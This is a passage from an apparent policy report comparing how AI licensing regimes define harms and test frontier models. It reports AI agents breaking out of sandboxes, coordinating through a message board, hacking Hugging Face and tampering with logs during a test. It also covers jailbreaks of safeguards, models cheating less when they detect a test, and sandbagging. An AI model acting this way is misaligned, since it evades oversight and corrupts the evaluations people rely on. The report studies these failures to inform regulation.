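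Besides approving individual models, CAISI could under the same draft require a company to specify, and keep to, limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on what it puts into developing them. Hashim and colleagues say that, together with the oversight rule, this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs, such as computing power, are easier to check. To limit growth in capabilities, officials would need a scale for measuring it, and a company could make its progress look slower by deliberately doing badly on the chosen tests.

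Most of these measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, companies could keep using new models internally without the tests until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this the draft's biggest problem.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a different limit on internal use: a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. In a June 2026 essay with the same title as his company's framework, he wrote that AI models now produce most of the code at the big AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely write a sensible line. A new model can therefore speed up work on its successor long before customers see it. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan, dated November 2026, also includes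 outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training.

A waiting period is simpler to run than a licence for every internal use. An inspector could check when the developer finished the model and then look for the model's work in the code for the next one. But the rule applies only to a "much stronger" model, so someone has to decide how much stronger is enough, and a company could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps.

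The wait alone would not have prevented the July break-in, because the agents were taking a test rather than building a new model, and the wait is partly meant to allow time for tests. The evaluators in Amodei's plan might have noticed the message board if they had been there and had access to the logs.

Of the three bills, the FRONTIER Act would involve the government least. Trahan has revised it since July, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, large developers would publish a safety framework covering their decisions about internal use and report catastrophic risks from models they used internally. The very largest would also hire an independent organisation to assess them continuously. A developer would not have to wait for approval before using or releasing a model, although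 the government could step in during an emergency.

Under those July rules, OpenAI might have had to report the break-in afterwards, because the bill lists loss of control among the incidents that developers must report. It also lists deception by a model trying to get round its developer's controls, but only outside a "designed evaluation". The exception makes sense for a test that invites a model to deceive, because developers would otherwise have to report the results they were looking for. In July, however, the agents tried to trick the scoring system during an evaluation meant to measure hacking. If deception had been the only ground for reporting, the exception could have applied, even though the agents had gone far beyond the task.

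### Configurations and uses

Licensing a configuration would cover much of what a training threshold leaves out. The application would state which tools the model has, what it may access, how many copies will run and who will use them. A regulator could approve a model for use as a chatbot and refuse to let it control a laboratory.

Configurations change constantly. A company may give its coding agent new tools every week, and few regulators could examine each version. The rules would have to define which changes are big enough to need a new application.

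ControlAI's application licence tries to do this for companies that build products on a licensed model. In ControlAI's US version, these companies would declare what customers would use the model for and in which sectors. Approval would be automatic if the product was substantially similar to one already licensed and the model had no significant new capabilities. ControlAI says this would stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for only one narrow use. That works when a company sells a model as a medical assistant but customers could also use it to write malware. It would do little about uses that the company had not thought of or that only its customers discovered.

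In July the intended configuration was cautious, with each agent working alone in its own sandbox. After the agents found the message board, they worked as a group and could share methods. Nobody at OpenAI had approved that change, and a licence for the original configuration would not have prevented it. The regulator would need the developer to monitor its agents and stop them when the system no longer matched the licence application.

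### The developer itself

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the developer in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They would base coverage on features of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research and development, rather than on the computation used to train a single model. A company can change how it trains its models while its budget stays the same, so a spending test would still cover it. Many of the relevant precautions also apply to the whole company, such as protecting its weights from theft and controlling how staff use unreleased systems. A high spending threshold would also exempt small firms.

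This approach fits the July break-in well. Whatever stage the model had reached, OpenAI was responsible for the sandboxes, the logs and the decision to run so many agents at once. A regulator could have inspected those arrangements before the test without first deciding whether the model was finished or in use. Anthropic reported similar escapes, and METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Since the problem occurred at several companies with different models, it makes sense to look at how companies run their tests.

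A regulator can check spending from a company's accounts, but the choice of figures matters. The July FRONTIER Act covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It adds duties for "large" developers, those with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development. The "very large" tier requires revenues above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Because the bill counts affiliates and covers the previous 36 months, a company could not easily avoid the rules by moving its research into a subsidiary.

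Under the revenue test, a laboratory that spent $3 billion of investors' money on AI but sold nothing would not count as a large developer, so it would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo a yearly audit. It would still have to report serious incidents if it had passed 10^26 operations. A federal draft from June 2026 would not have covered such a laboratory at all, because it applied a $50 million revenue threshold to every frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that state laws use a revenue test only to decide which developers count as large.

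A spending test would also miss a small team that downloads a powerful open-weights model and removes its safeguards, because the team might spend only a few thousand dollars, far below any threshold set for companies. To prevent this, a regulator would have to act earlier, when the original developer asks to publish the weights.

Licensing a developer also doesn't establish whether a particular model is safe. A company can have secure buildings, careful staff and well-run tests, and still train a model that gives anyone who asks a working recipe for a pathogen. To check a model against a list of harms, an examiner needs the model and a description of how people will use it. A developer's licence could set the rules for containing and monitoring tests from the first day of training. Each new model could then need a separate check against the list before it gets access to real systems, inside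 or outside the company.

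## Which harms are on the lists and how they got there

In December 2024, five US senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which turned the framework from Romney, Reed, Moran and King into legal text. Maggie Hassan was the fifth sponsor. The bill limited officials to five risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and cyber risks. It is a clear example of a closed list because it tied every step, from the test to the refusal, to those five risks. Congress ended its session about two weeks after the bill was introduced, without voting on it.

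### S. 5616, step by step

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. They also had to be either general-purpose or designed for work on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. A new office in the Commerce Department would have handled each model as follows:

1. The office designs an evaluation that measures whether a model adds to any of the five risks.
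2. The developer runs the evaluation on its own model and sends the office the results, with written notice that it wants to deploy the model.
3. The office may open a review, which it has to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice.
4. Officials mark the results against a standard rubric and decide whether the developer has done enough to prevent dangerous outputs.
5. If it has not, the head of the office may prohibit deployment, and has to explain why.
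6. The developer can submit more material and ask for another review, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Each route can take another 90 days.

To measure added risk, the office would first have set a baseline of what a person could do to create one of these threats without access to a covered model. The baseline would have included library books, search engines and smaller AI models, but not a rival's frontier model, so a developer could not have excused its model by pointing out that a competitor's was just as dangerous.

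Section 5 barred the office from requiring developers to use the evaluation "to test for risks other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber risks". The power to prohibit deployment had the same limit. The office had to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and report to Congress, but it could not act on its findings unless Congress passed another law.

The office would have held a veto, but the bill did not make developers wait for an answer. Section 8 required them to run the evaluation, notify the office and submit their findings. Section 9 prohibited deploying a model only if the office had already rejected it. A developer could therefore have sent its notice one day and released the model the next, with nearly all of the 90 days still to run. If the model had open weights, a veto after release would have come too late. The Commerce Secretary might have closed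 this gap through regulations on timing, which section 8 also allowed. Without them, S. 5616 was not quite a licensing bill, because a developer that heard nothing could go ahead.

Anyone who knowingly deployed a model the office had prohibited could have gone to prison for up to ten years, and other breaches could have led to fines of up to $1 million a day.

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill has a much broader list. Its "adverse AI incidents" include loss of control, scheming by an AI system, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition or the labour market. A regulator could test for some of these, but a 90-day review probably couldn't establish how a model will affect the labour market.

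### How American laws define a catastrophe

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" by both its size and its cause. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. It also has to involve a model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
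- evading the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use much the same definition. The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also includes most of it, with a few important changes.

Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the second cause does not apply, however many patients die. The July text changes this by adding cyber weapons to the first cause, alongside CBRN weapons, so a model's help in making a cyber weapon would count even if a person directed it.

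The words "single incident" also exclude large losses that build up over many smaller incidents. Suppose a model acting alone steals $10 million from each of 200 companies over a year. The losses total $2 billion, but no single theft comes close to $1 billion. FPF noticed that an earlier federal draft, from June 2026, left out the single-incident requirement. The thefts might have counted together under that draft, but the requirement was back in the July text.

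When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, their actions fit two of the three causes. They carried out a cyberattack with little human oversight and got out of their developer's control. However, nothing published about the attack suggests that it caused 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk if a similar group of agents might cause far more harm.

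The synchronised bond selling in the earlier example would not count under any of these laws. A market crash could easily cost more than $1 billion, but the models would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the independent organisations that assess the largest developers would ask whether the precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so even a listed harm would not automatically rule a model out. S. 5616 had no such balancing test, so a developer could not have defended a risky model by pointing to the medicines it might help discover.

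California uses its definition mainly to decide what developers must write about in their safety frameworks and report to the state, so officials and the public hear less about any harm it leaves out. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill in which Anthropic used similar wording to limit when the government could block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk above the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which California lists.

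Anthropic called the draft's policies "sensible". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, replied that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. His objection seems right on one point. A definition that causes few problems in a reporting law can cause many in a law about blocking models, because a harm it omits cannot be grounds for blocking a model.

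The SAFE AI Act would let the government set the safety standards itself, which gives officials more discretion than a fixed list of harms would. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes emergency powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" and names public safety, critical infrastructure and national security among the things at stake. Jacobs calls the bill "built to adapt as the technology changes". Hashim and colleagues describe a similar power in the MONITOR Act to block dangerous models, and they mention no fixed list. Officials could use such powers to respond to a new harm without waiting for Congress, but developers would have less predictability than a list provides.

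### Broader lists in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act has two lists that concern uses of AI rather than catastrophes. One, as adopted in 2024, bans eight practices, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, and reading employees' emotions at work. Some bans have exceptions; for example, reading emotions is allowed for medical or safety reasons. Only new EU legislation can change this list.

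The Act's other list covers high-risk uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the courts and elections

For example, a company may sell a program that ranks job applicants, but it must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. In most of these areas, the company checks its own compliance and does not need a regulator's permission. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts.

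In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and must judge the risks acceptable before releasing a model.

CSIS found that the EU covers more harms than any of the state laws and bills it compared. The EU also has a far lower threshold for reporting an incident. A single death, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to the environment is enough.

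China's list is longer and more precise. A technical committee issued the country's security standard for generative AI in 2024, and the government turned it into a national standard in 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The largest groups cover discrimination and political and otherwise illegal content, such as inciting subversion or undermining national unity. The others cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company generally has to assess it against these risks and register with the authorities, which in practice is close to a licence based on a list of harms.

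The 2024 version also sets pass rates. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of those drawn. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit is meant to stop a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything.

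A developer can calculate in advance whether its model will pass, as supporters of a list want. But the 90% applies to all 31 risks together. Some risks need only 20 questions in the bank of 2,000, so a model could fail every question on one of them and lose about one percentage point. That may be tolerable for misleading advertisements, but a model that gave working instructions for a nerve agent one time in ten would be a disaster. The 2024 standard warned companies about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but did not include these dangers among the numbered risks.

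The table compares the main lists.

| List | Harms | Closed? Who can change it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024, never enacted) | CBRN and cyber risks | Closed; Congress | Officials can prohibit deployment |
| EU AI Act, banned practices (as adopted in 2024) | Eight practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation | Closed; EU legislators | The practice is illegal, with some exceptions |
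| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Uses in eight areas, such as hiring and policing, and some product safety components | Amendable; the European Commission can add uses within the eight areas | The use is legal if the company meets set requirements |
| EU code of practice (2025) | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Open, because developers must look for other risks; the EU's AI Office oversees revisions | Developers assess the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level before release |
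| China's generative AI standard | 31 numbered risks, mostly about content | Mostly fixed, but with entries for "other" illegal or discriminatory content; the standards authorities | A public service has to pass before it can register |
| California's SB 53 | CBRN help, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control, above set thresholds | Closed; the legislature, on officials' recommendations | Safety framework, incident reports and fines |
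| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Closed; the legislature, though officials can write rules to apply the law | Much the same as California, with higher fines for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text, since revised) | As California, plus help with cyber weapons | Closed; Congress | Safety framework, incident reports and outside assessment; government can step in during an emergency |
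| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, above set thresholds | Closed; Congress | Government can block the model, but only for these harms |
| SAFE AI Act (2026 draft) | Dangers to public safety, infrastructure and national security, among others | Officials set the safety standards | Officials can block the model; developers are liable for its unintended actions |
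| MONITOR Act (2026) | Dangerous models, with no fixed list in Hashim and colleagues' account | Depends on the standard for approval | No release without approval |

### How a harm earns a place

Harms have often reached American lists because a government agency was already worried about them. S. 5616 opens with findings that cite warnings from the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence community and senior officials at several other agencies that AI could help people develop the five kinds of weapon the bill lists. The findings also cite a September 2023 Senate hearing where witnesses said the government might lack the powers to respond. No comparable group of agencies had warned about unemployment or election manipulation.

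Lawmakers also borrow from one another. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 singled out models that could help non-experts make CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. S. 5616 kept weapons and cyberattacks but dropped loss of control. CSIS reports that, among the state bills it compared, California's SB 53 was the first to include loss of control, and that New York, Illinois and Massachusetts followed.

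California dropped some harms from its list. An earlier bill, SB 1047, covered grave harm to public safety and security in general, as well as mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The law he signed a year later has no general category, doubles the damage threshold, and lowers the casualty threshold from 100 deaths in earlier bills to 50.

CSIS attributes much of the similarity between the lists to the people who worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped to write both California's official report on frontier AI and another part of the code. The same few companies commented on nearly every text, and CSIS found no input from the Global South. The groups of experts behind the five laws that name the same three harms overlapped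 to a large extent, so their agreement was not fully independent.

Under the EU's written criteria, the European Commission can add a use to the list of high-risk uses only if it falls within one of the list's eight areas and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider how many people the use affects, whether it has already caused harm, whether people can avoid it and how easy the result is to reverse. It must also consider the benefits, and whether the people affected have much less power than whoever uses the system.

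OpenAI has published stricter criteria for its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which dangerous abilities need special precautions. In the version of April 2025, an ability becomes a "tracked category" only if it meets all five of these conditions:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way in which the ability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
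- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not already do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is felt at once, or nobody could repair it afterwards.

OpenAI's threshold for severity is much higher than California's. An accident that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm unless it also did enormous economic damage.

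The December 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Under later criteria, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "high" level in a tracked category, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before deploying it. If it reaches the "critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

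OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a second group called research categories, which it studies but does not treat as reasons to hold back a model. Its 2025 criteria also put several forms of autonomy in this group, including a model's ability to copy itself and to undermine safeguards. When OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs in July 2026, their behaviour was closest to undermining safeguards, which is a research category, while their hacking belonged to a tracked category.

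OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with it in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse. A few months later, the EU code made harmful manipulation one of its four mandatory risks. The decisions reflect different ideas about what a list is for. Propaganda usually works slowly, people have always produced it without AI, and it is hard to show that a particular model changed an election. These are good reasons to leave it out if every harm on the list must be reliably testable and able to cause a sudden disaster, but much weaker ones if the list is meant to make developers look for anything that could damage society.

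Requiring a harm to be measurable keeps vague entries off the list. It also creates a particular problem for a licence, because a harm as dangerous as any on the list can be left off if researchers have not yet found a good test for it. OpenAI at least tracks such harms in its research categories. A closed list in a statute has no similar second group unless lawmakers create one, as the sponsors of S. 5616 tried to do by ordering studies of new risks.

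### The case for a short list

Developers can plan around a short list. Under S. 5616, a developer could have run the office's published evaluation on early versions of a model and fixed problems before applying. The bill's sponsors also wrote that new requirements should not keep new companies out of the industry. Each additional harm requires more tests and more specialists, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up.

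A regulator with only a few harms to judge can also build expertise in them. The sponsors of S. 5616 wanted staff with technical knowledge of AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Eight named agencies, including the National Security Agency and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons, would each have lent at least one employee for a year or more. They would have known roughly what makes a pathogen or a computer virus dangerous. It is harder to say whom to hire to judge "harm to democracy", or what a model would have to do to fail. The office could not have tested for everything with a 90-day deadline and an authorised budget of $50 million.

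This is a good argument for starting with harms that experts understand. It does not show that the other harms are less serious, and it weakens as researchers develop better tests.

A closed list also limits officials' power, which matters more for AI than for most products because people use chatbots to learn about politics. An official who can refuse a model for any "unacceptable" risk could put pressure on a company whose model produces criticism of the government. Members of Congress already worry about this, and the federal draft of June 2026 would have ordered a study of how the government pressures AI companies over what their models produce, according to FPF. A list can also allow political control, as China's standard does by including undermining national unity among its numbered risks. S. 5616 would have given American officials no lawful ground for refusing a model because of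 the political opinions in its output.

However, a short list still gives officials wide discretion if its entries are as broad as "cyber risks", which S. 5616 did not define. The power to prohibit a model applied only to risks "to national security", which would probably have excluded ordinary fraud, such as scam emails, but left many other cases open to dispute. The senators left most of those disputes to be settled by the evaluation and the rubric, which the office would have written after the bill became law.

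## How an applicant shows that a listed harm is under control

S. 5616 directed a federal office to design the tests for each model but did not say what result would count as a pass. A developer cannot show with a single test that, for example, its new model gives people no significant help in making a biological weapon. The regulator has to weigh several kinds of evidence and decide whether to grant the license if that evidence is inconclusive.

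### What the developer could submit

Capability tests are the cheapest evidence to gather. An examiner asks the model questions about a task such as growing viruses and compares its answers with those of experts. If the model does badly even after the examiner has tried hard to get good answers, it probably can't help anyone much with that task. A high score is harder to interpret, because a beginner may not be able to use a correct answer in a laboratory.

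An uplift trial estimates how much more harm someone can do with a model than without it. Researchers give one group the model and another group only the resources that the law treats as the baseline, which under S. 5616 would have included search engines and smaller AI models. They cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a safer task that needs similar skills.

If the model does have the dangerous ability, the developer can try to show that its safeguards stop users from reaching it. Examiners test this by attacking the safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes tests in which the institute got past the safeguards of every system it tried. But the time its staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between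 model generations. A licence that required unbreakable safeguards would have kept all of those systems off the market. A regulator could instead require that breaking the safeguards take a minimum amount of expert effort, but several hours would hardly delay a group that is planning an attack over months. For a model with open weights, this kind of evidence shows little because users can remove the safeguards.

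Outside inspectors can check things a test score doesn't cover, such as whether the developer tested the version it plans to release and reported all the results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that even a company trying to be open can give an incomplete report. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth case.

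A safety case combines all this evidence in one argument. The developer might claim that selling access to the model will not materially help anyone make a biological weapon. It could support this by arguing that the model lacks the ability to help, or that the model has the ability but its safeguards will hold until staff notice the misuse. Each argument rests on assumptions that a reviewer can check. The argument from safeguards, for example, fails if someone steals the weights, so the developer also needs to show that the weights are secure. But the developer writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, so the regulator needs people whose job is to find gaps in it.

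### Who has to prove it

An applicant for a licence normally bears the burden of proof. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier models, adapts the process that American regulators use for new types of aircraft. While a model is in training, the regulator writes a list of requirements and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. The developer then runs the experiments on the finished model, and the regulator checks the results. *Certified Safe* says that two of the plan's main difficulties are writing specific and complete requirements and inventing reliable experiments to test them.

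Since 1938, American law has required companies to submit evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. The requirement followed a disaster in 1937, when a company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model in an emergency but would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger.

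If the evidence is unclear, a developer that bears the burden of proof has to keep its model off the market, whereas the model can stay on the market if the government bears the burden. The burden also affects how much evidence is available, because the developer has the model, the test logs and the engineers who built it. A developer that needs a licence has a reason to provide evidence from these sources, while a regulator that must prove danger first has to obtain it.

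Nobody can prove that a model will never help anyone do harm. A regulator that puts the burden of proof on developers therefore has to say how much risk it will accept, or it will have to refuse every capable model.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory shows how much depends on the burden of proof. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

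The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

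Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), though this could also have been chance. More people in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. On the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

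So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

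Suppose the licensing rule is that a model must not double a beginner's chance of success. If the developer has to prove that its model meets the rule, this trial would lead to refusal, because the range goes up to 2.62. If the regulator has to prove that the model breaks the rule, the same trial would lead to approval. It doesn't even prove that the model helps, since the range includes 1, which means no effect.

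A licensing office could have concluded from the trial that access to mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, and that a very large average effect was unlikely. It could also have learned not to treat a model's high score on a biology test as proof that the model helps beginners.

The trial could not have shown that the models were safe for everyone, because it did not include trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. It may also have understated the risk because participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, the trial made success easier in other ways, since participants did not have to obtain their own materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each step as a separate task. The researchers warn against using the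 result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial is also out of date as evidence about a new model. Two new models came out during the trial, and the researchers gave participants access to both. They published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. An office that used those results to license a model in December 2026 would be judging it by systems from well over a year earlier. To use a trial like this for a licence, a developer would have to start it on an early version of the model and then show that the final version was not much better at biology.

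### What 300 clean results establish

Examiners can repeat a test of a model's answers much more often than a laboratory trial. Suppose they make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and never succeed. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find out how high it could plausibly be, a statistician looks for the rate at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

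(1 − *r*)^300 = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 0.01

The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1% per attempt. The real rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out one success in every hundred attempts. At that rate, a million similar attempts by users would produce about 10,000 dangerous answers.

The million attempts must be similar to the ones tested. If all 300 trials were requests for help with a weapon, the result applies only to such requests, which are a tiny share of what people ask. But someone who wants a weapon can keep trying, and if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give them a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

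The examiners would need about three million clean results to bring the upper bound down to one in a million. A computer can send three million requests, but if most are rewordings of the same few questions, they are not independent and provide much weaker evidence than three million independent requests would. An attacker may also think of a method that none of them covers. The licence application should therefore explain how the examiners chose the attempts as well as how many they made.

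### Why a longer list holds up more safe models

Tests can also go wrong in the other direction, by flagging a danger that a model does not pose. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent. With one harm on the list, a safe model passes 95% of the time. With five harms it has to pass five tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With 31 harms, the number on China's list, it is about 80%. (China pools most of its test questions, so this is not the failure rate there.)

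Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent. If one faulty marking program causes several false alarms at once, fewer safe models are held up than calculated. Even so, each harm added to the list, however sensible, gives a safe model another chance to fail, so lawmakers should ask whether the danger is serious enough to justify the extra delays.

The regulator could make each test more lenient. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% with 31 harms, each test could have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.17%. Unless the examiners also collected much more data, they would miss more of the dangerous models.

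Alternatively, the regulator could repeat any test that a model fails and refuse the licence only after a second failure. If the two results are independent, this cuts the share of safe models held up by a list of 31 harms from 80% to about 7%. But dangerous models also get a second chance, so a test that catches 90% of them the first time would catch only 81% overall. That drop may be acceptable for misleading claims in advertising, but it is harder to accept for biological weapons.

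### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in use as in the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. The institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it, and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

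The regulator needs to know whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. It may behave the same way. It might also be just as suspicious during ordinary work, in which case the test could still be a fair guide to its behavior there.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure this for a closely related Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment gave the model a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. If the pattern holds, an official who saw only the 7% would underestimate the cheating by a factor of almost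 five.

A licence could require developers to run important tests both ways and submit both results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) says Anthropic has published less on this than a regulator would need. In 43% of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made. But the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

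Tests of ability have a different weakness, since a model could hide a skill by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, explains that the EU's code of practice requires developers to reduce this risk and to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. A regulator could apply a margin by treating a model as somewhat more capable than its scores indicate, though nobody knows how large the margin should be for a model that is sandbagging.

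An examiner may sometimes be unable to reach a verdict. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that when Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, the model showed so much awareness of the tests that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. If the developer bore the burden of proof, it would not get a licence in such a case.

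### Government testers or private verifiers

Hashim and colleagues point out that, of the three bills now before Congress, only the SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing itself. The other two rely on private verifiers. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would need its own government licence and could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then issue an emergency order.

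Private verifiers can pay salaries closer to those of AI companies, which makes it easier to recruit people who understand the models. But the developer pays the verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient to keep its client. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests the usual remedies for auditors, such as changing them regularly or having someone other than the developer choose them. The July bill would have a congressional watchdog report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. An earlier draft went further by letting CAISI take away the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or used obsolete methods, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act from Rep. Obernolte's office. The same draft would have protected verifiers from claims over losses caused by models they had audited.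 Few firms might risk the work without that protection, but it would also give verifiers less reason to be careful.

The institute also argues that there is little need for a private assessment industry at present. Governments usually turn to private assessors when they have too many products to test themselves, and there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers can also use classified information about weapons, which matters for several of the harms on American lists. The workload could grow if every new version and internal use needs a test, but for now the institute sees no meaningful supply of private auditors qualified to examine frontier models. It wrote that in June 2026, and the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

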